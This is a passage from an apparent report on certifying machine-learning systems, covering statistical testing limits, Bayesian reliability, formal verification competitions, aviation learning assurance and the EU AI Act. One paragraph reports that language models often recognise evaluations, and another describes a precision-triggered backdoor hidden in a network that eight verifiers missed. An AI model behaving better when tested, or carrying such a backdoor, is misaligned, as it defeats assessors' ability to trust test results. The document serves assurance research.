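Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA at about the same time. For a system that may fail with probability one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a single failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies.

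Butler and Finelli then looked for ways around the problem. Engineers sometimes fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent after six repairs. But if the trend had continued, the program would have needed 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the last fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Another idea is to run several separately written programs and use the majority output, which would work very well if the programs failed independently. But showing that they fail independently at such low failure rates would again take an impossible amount of testing.

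They found one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are equivalent to more than a million years of use. An emergency system that rarely has to act might come close to this, but a runway detector that processes ten pictures a second does not.

Neither paper is about machine learning, and conventional aircraft software faces the same limit. In an unkind summary, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) says that aviation authorities require a very low failure probability, cannot prove that a product achieves it, and so certify by some other, insufficient method. That method consists of tracing and code coverage, which learned models do not support. An assessor of a learned model therefore has to rely more heavily on testing, which cannot show that the failure probability is low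 enough.

How far testing can certify a system depends on the level of reliability claimed. Littlewood and Strigini are often cited as setting a fixed numerical ceiling, but they deny ever doing so. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible since 1993, though Littlewood and Strigini warn that the assessor must then trust the simulator and the program that checks the results. Many products also need only modest reliability. In their earlier paper, they note that human surgeons err often enough for a moderately reliable robot to reduce the risk. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) concludes that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

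### Adding what is already known

Unlike the 3/n rule, Bayesian methods take into account what the assessor knew before the test. The assessor expresses this earlier evidence as a probability distribution over possible failure rates (the prior), then updates the prior with the test results.

How much confidence a test can justify depends heavily on prior knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and watches a system run for t hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is one half. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more. An assessor who has time for only a thousand hours of testing, and wants even odds of a million more, must essentially believe the system is that reliable before testing begins.

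A full prior contains many assumptions that nobody can justify. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for much less, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, then finds the prior that agrees with this statement and gives the least favourable result. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most p, a less ambitious figure than ε, is at least

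θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The formula assumes that a good system only just meets ε and that a bad one is only just worse than p, which makes the two as hard to tell apart as possible.

Suppose an assessor wants to certify a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 trials and is already 90 per cent sure that the rate is no more than one in 10,000. About 830 failure-free trials then give 95 per cent confidence, compared with 3,000 under the 3/n rule. If the assessor is initially only 50 per cent sure, the method needs about 3,300 trials, which is no improvement on the 3/n rule. For the aircraft requirement, a similar 90 per cent belief reduces three billion hours to about 830 million, still too many to test. Prior evidence is therefore useful for moderate targets, but for extreme ones it would have to supply nearly all of the confidence.

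Such a strong belief about a learned model is hard to justify. One source of support is the record of earlier products made in the same way. If n earlier projects all succeeded, and the assessor began with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92 per cent after ten successes. But a project counts as a success only if its product achieved the extreme reliability, which takes decades of service to find out. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, a 2019 paper on the same Bayesian approach, suggests pairing the learned model with a simple safety system that contains no machine learning. Engineers can verify that system by older methods, and their confidence in it can support the prior belief.

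The mathematics also depends on independent trials. A thousand consecutive frames from one landing are closer to one trial than to a thousand. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports from earlier work that small departures from independence can significantly change the conclusions. A long run without failures may mean that the system is reliable, or that the tests were all alike. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor may need an infeasible amount of testing to rule out the second explanation. A few early failures can help, because later successes then show that the outcomes are not perfectly correlated.

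Poor records cause similar trouble. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either lets a self-driving car proceed or intervenes. If the log shows only that the monitor failed, the assessor cannot tell whether it missed a danger or intervened unnecessarily. They found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs even when trying to be cautious.

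### When use differs from the test

Even a perfect test describes the domain only as it was at the time of sampling. If the distribution of inputs then shifts, the result can be misleading even though the model hasn't changed. ISO's draft standard on statistical testing gives the example of a speech recogniser for the German of Germany, which may be used by Austrian speakers. The draft also points out that a different mix of familiar inputs is enough to cause the problem. If the recogniser gets 97 per cent of men's sentences right and 91 per cent of women's, it scores 94 per cent when half the callers are women, but 92.2 per cent when four in five are.

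Schweighofer and colleagues give a limit on the damage. Let err(P) be the model's average error in the tested domain P, and err(Q) its average error in the new domain Q. Then

|err(P) − err(Q)| ≤ d(P, Q)

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any one set of inputs. The limit holds only if the right answer for each input stays the same. It is also much more reassuring for common errors than for rare ones. A shift of 0.01 can lower an accuracy of 94 per cent to 93 per cent at worst. But it can raise a failure rate of one in 1,000 to 11 in 1,000, so a small shift can wipe out the result of a very long test.

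One response is to certify performance separately for each kind of situation. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for safety-relevant learned components, estimates a failure probability for each one. If fog becomes more common, the operator can recalculate the overall failure rate from the existing estimates. But each situation needs enough test samples of its own, and the method does not cover situations that nobody listed. ISO's draft therefore requires operators to regularly collect new data from use and check the model against the original thresholds.

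Some language models can recognise a test, which is a difficulty that the runway detector does not have. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and had them estimate which were which. Given a random item of each kind, the best model would rate the test item as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human baseline. This matters if a model behaves better when it detects a test, because its test results then no longer predict its behaviour in use, however many samples the assessor draws. Test inputs taken from real traffic are harder to recognise, but a developer has little real traffic before release.

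## Certifying by mathematical proof

Nearly all the inputs that a model could receive remain untested, however many samples an assessor draws. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 255. If an attacker can change each value by up to 8 in either direction, there are about 17^3072 altered versions of that picture, a number with some 3,780 digits. Supporters of formal verification conclude that only a mathematical proof can cover them all.

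The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, up to a limit ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

A verifier is a program that takes f, x and ε and tries to determine whether this property holds. It may prove the property, find a counterexample or stop without an answer. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time.

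A model is not necessarily fragile if a verifier cannot reach a result. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and provability are independent. A network may withstand every small change to its input even though no tool can prove it. A simple linear model is easy to analyse but may also be easy to fool.

### Exact solving

Most verifiers work on networks built from ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z and outputs max(0, z), so it passes on a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. If we knew which units were passing on their sums, the whole network would reduce to one linear formula, and we could find its worst input with routine linear programming. But a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 on-off patterns.

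In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that avoids trying most of these patterns. It first ignores the rule that ties each unit's output to its sum, and solves the remaining linear problem, which is easy. It then repairs the units that break the rule, one at a time, and splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only when a unit keeps needing repair.

ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, is still a standard test for proof methods. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the set-up in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The system has 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. Five inputs describe the two aircraft, including their distance apart and speeds, and five outputs score the possible advisories. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict"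 if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This is stronger than local robustness because it covers a range of distances, angles and speeds instead of the neighbourhood of one recorded encounter. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds for each of its 186 checks on these networks.

Katz's group also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on a large family of notoriously hard puzzles. One such puzzle is to decide whether some choice of yes or no for each variable satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". This is easy to encode as a network, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A unit that computes ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. For each variable x, the quantity x − ReLU(2x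 − 1) is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so it penalises values in between. An input that makes all these quantities zero exists only if the puzzle has a solution, and a complete verifier would have to find it. The contest includes 100 networks built on this principle because their correct answers are known in advance and they expose bugs in the verifiers.

NP-completeness describes how hard the worst cases are. Real networks are often easier to verify, but an assessor cannot tell beforehand how long a particular proof will take.

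### Bounds and branches

Faster methods calculate limits on what each unit can output. Consider a toy runway detector with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and two units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
score = h₁ − h₂

The detector reports a runway if the score is positive, and here the score is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Suppose each input may change by up to 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, so h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the detector reports a runway for all of these inputs. This method, interval bound propagation, needs only a few sums per unit.

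Interval arithmetic becomes too imprecise as ε grows. With changes of up to 0.25, h₁ may be as low as 0.5 and h₂ as high as 0.7, so the method can only guarantee a score of at least −0.2, even though no input in the range produces a negative score. The calculation combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.35, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.85, and x₁ cannot be both. In an extreme case, two identical neurons have outputs that range from 0 to 1. Their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats them as unrelated and puts it between −1 and 1. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer in a deep network.

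Linear bound propagation reduces the error by carrying formulas forward instead of plain numbers. When the changes are at most 0.25, the sum inside h₂ lies between −0.3 and 0.7. Over that range, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line 0.7z + 0.21. Putting the line in place of h₂ gives

score ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.7(x₁ − x₂) − 0.21 = 0.3x₁ + 1.7x₂ − 0.21 ≥ 0.15

Most of x₁ has cancelled out, and the proof succeeds.

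With changes of up to 0.35, even this bound drops to −0.15, and the verifier has to branch, splitting the inputs into those for which h₂ is off and those for which it is on. If h₂ is off, the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.3. If h₂ is on, the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. Both cases are safe, so the property holds.

| Largest change to each input | Guaranteed score, intervals | Guaranteed score, linear bounds | Guaranteed score, with branching |
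|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | −0.60 | −0.15 | 0.10 |

Branch and bound combines the two ideas. It calculates bounds, splits an undecided unit into its two cases, and repeats until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. With k undecided units, it may have to check 2^k cases, so much of the research is about which unit to split first and how to rule out many cases at once.

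### Guarantees built into the model

Another approach is to design the network so that a proof is cheap. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Finding the exact constant of an ordinary network is itself very hard (NP-hard), as *LiST* (2026) points out, and multiplying the constants of the layers usually gives a hugely pessimistic figure. Designers therefore build each layer with a constant of 1, which makes the product 1 as well. For ordinary straight-line distance, Brau and colleagues give the radius within which the answer cannot change as

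R = (top score − second score) ÷ (L√2)

If L is 1 and the top score leads by 0.5, then R is about 0.35. The network computes this radius as it classifies each new picture, so an operator could send pictures with a small radius to a person. A verifier that may need many minutes per picture is too slow to do this in a moving vehicle.

Transformers, the design behind today's language models, use attention layers that have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built substitute layers that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

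Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, because it never looks inside. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the best-known version in 2019. The method adds random noise to the picture many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA a lower limit on the probability of the top answer, and pB an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up. The combined classifier then keeps its answer within the radius

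R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, if σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and R is about 0.64.

The formula works because moving the picture by a distance r only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the shift lowers the top answer's probability to Φ(1.28 − r/0.5) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(−1.28 + r/0.5). Both probabilities equal one half when r is 0.64, so an attacker who moves the picture less than that cannot change the top answer.

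This guarantee is statistical because pA is estimated from a sample of votes. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the 3/n rule gives pA of at least 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence, and with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is at most 1.37. Using 100,000 copies would raise that limit only to about 2.0. The guarantee covers only the slow, voting version of the model, so a seller who ships the original classifier alone cannot claim it.

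### What the tools can prove in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a contest called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 contest, in which eight teams took part. Eleven entered in 2026. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

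The main track in July 2026 had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. It proved the property for 1,982 problems and found a counterexample for 1,182. It uses linear bounds with branch and bound, much as in the toy example, but runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding agent Claude Code write it over two months.

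The 94 per cent is a share of the problems set, not of the networks in use. Researchers propose the problems and set the time limits, and some remove problems that are too easy or already have known counterexamples. A deliberately basic tool solved 46 per cent. The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the largest appears in only 18 problems, some of which alter a single pixel. The two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible.

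For image classifiers, the usual summary figure is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly and for which local robustness has been proved. *LiST* notes that this figure is never higher than the true accuracy under attack. The table gives leading results that hold without statistical uncertainty. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in a thousand. "Each value" limits the change to each brightness value separately, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Total" limits the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

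| Images and limit ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value 2/255 | 7-layer convolutional | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, each value 8/255 | 7-layer convolutional | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, total 36/255 | 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, total 108/255 | 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
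| ImageNet, total 36/255 | 2 billion parameters | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, total 1 | 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes the larger networks, which are built with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Earlier networks of this kind mostly had fewer than 100 million parameters and gained little from growing, while these were still improving at 2 billion. Smoothing does better on ImageNet, but its guarantee is only statistical. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71 per cent certified accuracy at a total distance of 0.5 by using an image generator to remove the noise before classifying.

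Guarantees greatly reduce accuracy. Good ImageNet classifiers without a guarantee are right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the best certified network in the table. The proofs can also be slow. For six networks trained to be easy to verify, including the two 7-layer ones in the table, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 pictures within 1,000 seconds each.

### Small changes and real attacks

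The most common objection is that these distances have little to do with what attackers do. A total change of 36/255 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture moves each value by less than a tenth of one brightness step, which is too little for an ordinary image file to record. But a white sticker covering 10 by 10 black pixels changes 300 values from 0 to 1, a total distance of √300, or about 17, which is more than 120 times the certified limit. Someone disguising a malicious program has even less reason to keep the changes small, as long as the program still works.

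Supporters reply that ε is only the simplest way to describe a set of inputs, and that a verifier can handle more meaningful sets. VNN-COMP has several examples. In one, a second network turns a picture and a few numbers into a slanted version of that picture, and the verifier proves that the classifier is right for all values of those numbers within a range. Another covers a robot's view of a room as its camera moves.

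These examples are only slightly closer to real conditions. The camera problem covers movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Where a network generates the pictures, the proof applies to the pictures that the network can generate, which may differ from what a camera would record.

The objection is therefore strong against claims that certified accuracy protects against attackers in general. It is weaker where the threat is a small disturbance, such as electrical noise in a sensor, or where the inputs are a few measured quantities, as in ACAS Xu.

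### Proofs about ideal arithmetic

Proofs usually treat weights and inputs as exact real numbers, but computers round after every step. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this rounding can invalidate a proof. They took pictures for which a complete verifier had proved robustness and darkened them until the proof only just succeeded. Among the altered versions each proof covered, they took the one closest to being misclassified and made random changes of less than a millionth to it. They tested 32 pictures from each of two image sets on five common ways of running the network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a picture that the proof covered but the network misclassified.

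Proving robustness for a slightly larger ε than one claims does not guarantee protection against rounding errors, according to Jia and Rinard, because someone who designs the network can make those errors as large as they like. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built such networks in *No Soundness in the Real World* by exploiting the fact that the order of additions can change the result on a computer. In standard double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes to 0, because the computer cannot store 2^53 + 1 and rounds it down, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes to 1.

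They hid a unit that performs a sum like this inside a network that reads handwritten digits. The result of the sum reveals what kind of computer the network is running on, and can switch on a backdoor. One of their networks classified 98.11 per cent of digits correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11 per cent at another. None of the eight well-known verifiers they tested detected this backdoor. All eight also missed the hardest version based on the order of additions, although that version never activated in the eight computing environments they tried.

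The proofs are still useful. If the supplier is honest, rounding matters mainly for inputs very close to the limit. If the supplier may be dishonest, an assessor would have to verify the network as it will run, with the same precision and order of operations. Szász and colleagues think this is feasible only where the computing environment is tightly fixed. A dedicated aircraft computer could meet that condition much more easily than a cloud service that spreads its work over different machines. Jia and Rinard suggest using networks with coarsely rounded weights and signals, so that the verifier's arithmetic can match the computer's exactly.

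Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. In the 2026 contest, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and the winner gave one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues want future contests to require a written proof that a separate program can examine, so an assessor would not have to trust the verifier.

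### Properties nobody can write down

A verifier can only check a property that is written as a formula. ACAS Xu is a favourable case because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and aviation engineers can state in those terms what the system must not advise. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, contributed another to the contest, a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. Its properties include a requirement that readings in certain ranges produce estimates within a stated range.

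No comparable formula exists for "this X-ray shows a weapon in a bag". A proof of local robustness around one picture of a knife covers tiny changes to the brightness of that picture, but not the same knife turned on its edge or a different knife. An assessor with a formula for all pictures of weapons could use it to find weapons and would not need the network. The runway detector has the same problem. Tambon and colleagues conclude that a specification for a learned system must cover the data and the learning process as well as the code.

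Text is harder still, as one VNN-COMP benchmark on chatbot safety illustrates. Its designers wanted small networks that reliably recognise questions about whether the chatbot is human and medical queries that could lead to harmful advice. They collected sentences, generated several rewordings of each, and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box around the numbers for each group of rewordings. The verifier must prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in each box.

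The verifier can often do this in seconds, because each network's hidden layer has only 128 units. But the box only approximates the set of all sentences with this meaning. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside it, and the box may contain points that correspond to no sentence or to a sentence with a different meaning. The proof covers only the box, so someone still has to judge, by sampling or inspection, how well the box represents the meaning.

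Proofs of partial properties are still useful. A proof that an estimate never leaves a sensible range rules out a class of failures, even if it does not show that the estimate is right, and an assessor can accept it as part of the evidence. For image and language models, though, the properties that buyers care about most are usually ones nobody can formalise.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from single networks to whole AI systems and their effects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model may include uncertainty,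 and the proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

They argue mainly that tests cannot rule out rare and catastrophic behaviour in very capable systems, particularly if a system might behave differently when tested. They also expect AI to do much of the work of building world models and finding proofs, which would remove the labour that has confined formal methods to small programs.

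Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), replies that a proof concerns symbols in a model, not the world. He argues that, for the threats that matter most, nobody can model the world in enough detail or measure its current state precisely enough. Proving that a laboratory assistant will never help create a dangerous virus, for example, would require a model of human biology that could identify dangerous genetic sequences. Even in theory, no checker can decide every rule about behaviour for every program.

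Vibecheck supports the proposal's expectation about labour, since an AI agent wrote most of a verifier that nearly matched the best in the field. It does not help with the world model or the specification, the parts Dickson doubts.

Small versions of the full scheme already exist in control engineering. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers nine standard control tasks, each described by two to six numbers such as position and speed. It combines the controller, the equations of motion and the safety limits into a single network. The verifier must show that a system starting within a defined safe region never leaves it. Another benchmark requires a proof that a small drone returns to stable flight. To keep the problem manageable, its designers replaced the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to imitate it. A successful proof therefore applies to that network, and engineers still need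 flight tests to find out how closely the real drone matches it.

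## Certifying the development process and the written safety argument

Sampling and proof examine the finished model. When neither can cover enough of what the model might do, an assessor can examine how the developer made it. Other industries do the same with products they cannot fully check. A surgeon cannot test a scalpel for sterility just before using it, so the hospital relies on a record that the scalpel spent 15 minutes in steam at 121 °C. Aviation authorities rely on DO-178C, a standard for developing flight software, because they cannot fully check the finished software.

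### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA calls its version of this idea learning assurance and describes it in a March 2024 concept paper. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with increasingly detailed requirements down the left side and tests of increasingly large assemblies up the right. EASA extends the V into a W to include data and training.

The developer starts by writing requirements for the learned component, which cover safety, security and the ability to recognise inputs unlike those it was built for. The developer also defines the component's application domain, which EASA calls the operational design domain. For the runway detector, this would set ranges for altitude, time of day, visibility and camera properties such as blur from vibration. These ranges may be narrower than the whole aircraft's. If the detector's domain excludes heavy snow, pilots flying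 in heavy snow must find the runway some other way. The developer also writes requirements for the data, including where they came from, how people labelled them and how separate the test set must be from the other data.

Next, the developer collects data across the domain and divides them into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set for the final check. EASA suggests checking whether the data are complete by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the examples in each. Six parameters with ten ranges each make a million boxes, so many will stay empty unless the developer has millions of pictures. Some properties of pictures do not fit into boxes. EASA accepts that nobody can codify every possible background, and that judging completeness usually takes experts a lot of work.

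Before training, the developer records the type of model, the loss function, and the acceptable levels of performance and robustness. Afterwards, the developer must show that the training is reproducible. EASA does not accept components that keep learning in service.

EASA also asks for a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error during development and the error in operation. One classic bound depends on the number of training examples, n, and on the VC dimension, d, which measures how many different patterns a type of model can fit. With probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap is smaller than

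√[(d × log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) ÷ n]

If n is 100,000, d is 10,000 and δ is 0.05, the gap could be as large as 55 percentage points, so the bound allows a model with 2 per cent errors in training to be wrong more than half the time in use. Reducing the bound to one point would take about 1.2 billion pictures, and large networks usually have a much higher d. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data. For now, developers can derive a bound from a large separate test set, but that means relying on statistical testing again.

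Verification begins with the model's score on the test set. The developer then checks whether small changes in the training data or the random starting weights produce a very different model, and whether the trained model's output stays stable under camera noise. Robustness tests cover conditions such as fog and snow, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial examples. If a bad result leads the developer to change the data or the training, the test set may no longer be independent, and EASA warns that the developer may need a new one.

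EASA wants performance results for every pair of domain parameters. Ten parameters, each divided into ten ranges, form 45 pairs with 4,500 combinations to test, compared with ten billion combinations for all ten parameters together. Testing in pairs makes the work feasible, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, a wet runway and a dirty lens are all present.

Finally, engineers move the model to the aircraft's computer. They remove the parts used only for training, convert the file and may simplify the arithmetic. Jia and Rinard used altered pictures to show that rounding can change a network's answers, so this step needs its own evidence. The developer checks that the converted model has kept its properties, repeats the test on it, and tests it again with the real sensors attached.

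This chain of evidence is harder to assemble for a model that the applicant bought. EASA lets the applicant rely on the supplier's documents for much of the training evidence, but if those documents are inadequate, the applicant has to meet the objectives another way, which may be impossible without the supplier's data. The applicant must also find and deactivate any functions it does not use. This is reasonable for a runway detector that also recognises ships, but hard for a general-purpose language model, because nobody has listed all its functions.

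Three further objectives deal with attacks. The applicant identifies the threats, including altered inputs, poisoned data and repeated queries that reveal how the model works, then documents the defences and verifies that they work. EASA admits that there is no commonly recognised protection that works in all cases, and that a learned component's protection may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. It therefore wants designers to make these systems fail safely under unforeseen attacks.

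### Rules and standards in draft

Learning assurance is still guidance. EASA's first proposed rules, from November 2025, set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The comment period ended in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal, scheduled for 2026 according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a third issue of its concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and operations with no person present.

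The aviation industry is writing a standard for learned components, as it did for conventional software with DO-178C. SAE International, a US-based engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, set up a joint committee for this in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft of the standard, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, until mid-September 2025. At a meeting with the US regulator that August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, and EUROCAE still lists the document as a draft with that date. EUROCAE plans to follow the standard with a report on information security, including attacks, at the end of 2026 and supporting material in June 2027.

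### A certificate for the organisation

Outside aviation, a company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. The standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and routines for handling AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Auditors from a certification body read the documents, interview staff and check samples of the records.

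The certificate means that the auditors found a working management system within a stated scope, which may be a single department. The standard sets no minimum accuracy or robustness, and the auditors need not test any model. For example, a company might require a robustness review before each release. The reviewer records that the runway detector finds only 60 per cent of runways in fog, and a manager with the right authority accepts the risk. The auditors may find no fault with this process. A buyer can infer from the certificate that the company has a procedure for reviewing robustness, which is useful, but must still ask how well the detector performs in fog.

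### Who assesses a system under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a quality management system and a technical file for each high-risk system. Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, determines who checks them. In some cases the assessor must be a notified body, an outside organization that a national authority has designated.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, such as remote face recognition, whose maker has fully applied the official standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker chooses |
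| Biometric system whose maker has not fully applied them, or for which none exist | A notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | The maker |
| Safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment, such as many medical devices | The outside body, under the law for that product |

Under the EU AI Act, makers assess most types of stand-alone high-risk system themselves. The maker checks its own quality system and technical file, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. This counts as conformity assessment, but no independent body certifies the system. The Act's preamble justifies this choice on the grounds that existing certifiers are experienced in product safety, while these systems carry different risks. A maker of face-recognition software, however, cannot choose self-assessment until there are official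 standards to apply, and those standards are late.

The Act leaves aircraft largely to aviation law. EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Annex IV of the Act lists what the technical file must contain. For robustness, the maker must describe the test procedures and test data, name the metrics, and include dated and signed test reports. The maker must also describe the cybersecurity measures, which under Article 15 must address, where appropriate, the kinds of attack that the draft cybersecurity standard covers, such as poisoning and adversarial examples. If the maker has not applied official standards, it must instead explain in the file how the system meets the requirements. Buyers do not normally receive the file, but the instructions for use must give the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that users can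 expect.

### From a file to an argument

A safety case must explain why the evidence, taken together, shows that the system is safe. A technical file can lack this explanation even when it contains every required document. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), published in 2021 by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York, gives a method for making the argument for learned components. Its stages resemble EASA's, but at each stage the developer also writes part of the argument, using a template that links claims to evidence.

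Take the claim that the runway detector finds the runway in at least 99.9 per cent of approaches within its domain, and that this is safe enough. Following AMLAS, a developer might break it down like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A rate of 99.9 per cent is enough | Analysis of what happens when the detector misses a runway |
| The data suit the task | Counts by airport, weather and time of day, and an audit of the labels |
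| The developer trained the model soundly | A log of the models tried and the reasons for the final choice |
| The model reaches 99.9 per cent on data its developers never saw | Results from a separate verification team |
| The result still holds on the aircraft | Repeat tests on the aircraft's computer, and flight trials |

The developer can divide these sub-claims further, for example by splitting the fourth into separate claims about clear weather, night and fog. The evidence for fog could be 3,000 independent approaches without a miss, which is enough to support a success rate of at least 99.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. An assessor can then challenge particular links in the argument. If all 3,000 approaches took place at four airports, they were hardly independent, and the sub-claim about the data is also in doubt. If the development team had seen the pictures, the fourth sub-claim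 loses its support. Under AMLAS, the developer keeps the verification data from that team for this reason.

Claims about attackers are harder to break down into smaller claims, because the list of possible attacks is open-ended. The developer can argue only that the system withstands the attacks in a stated threat model, and an assessor has to judge whether that model is realistic.

A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors and officials had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that they had missed the dangers a careful analysis would have revealed, partly because they assumed an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years was safe anyway. People who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system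 is safe, so an assessor needs to look for evidence that it isn't.

### Compliance programmes for attacks

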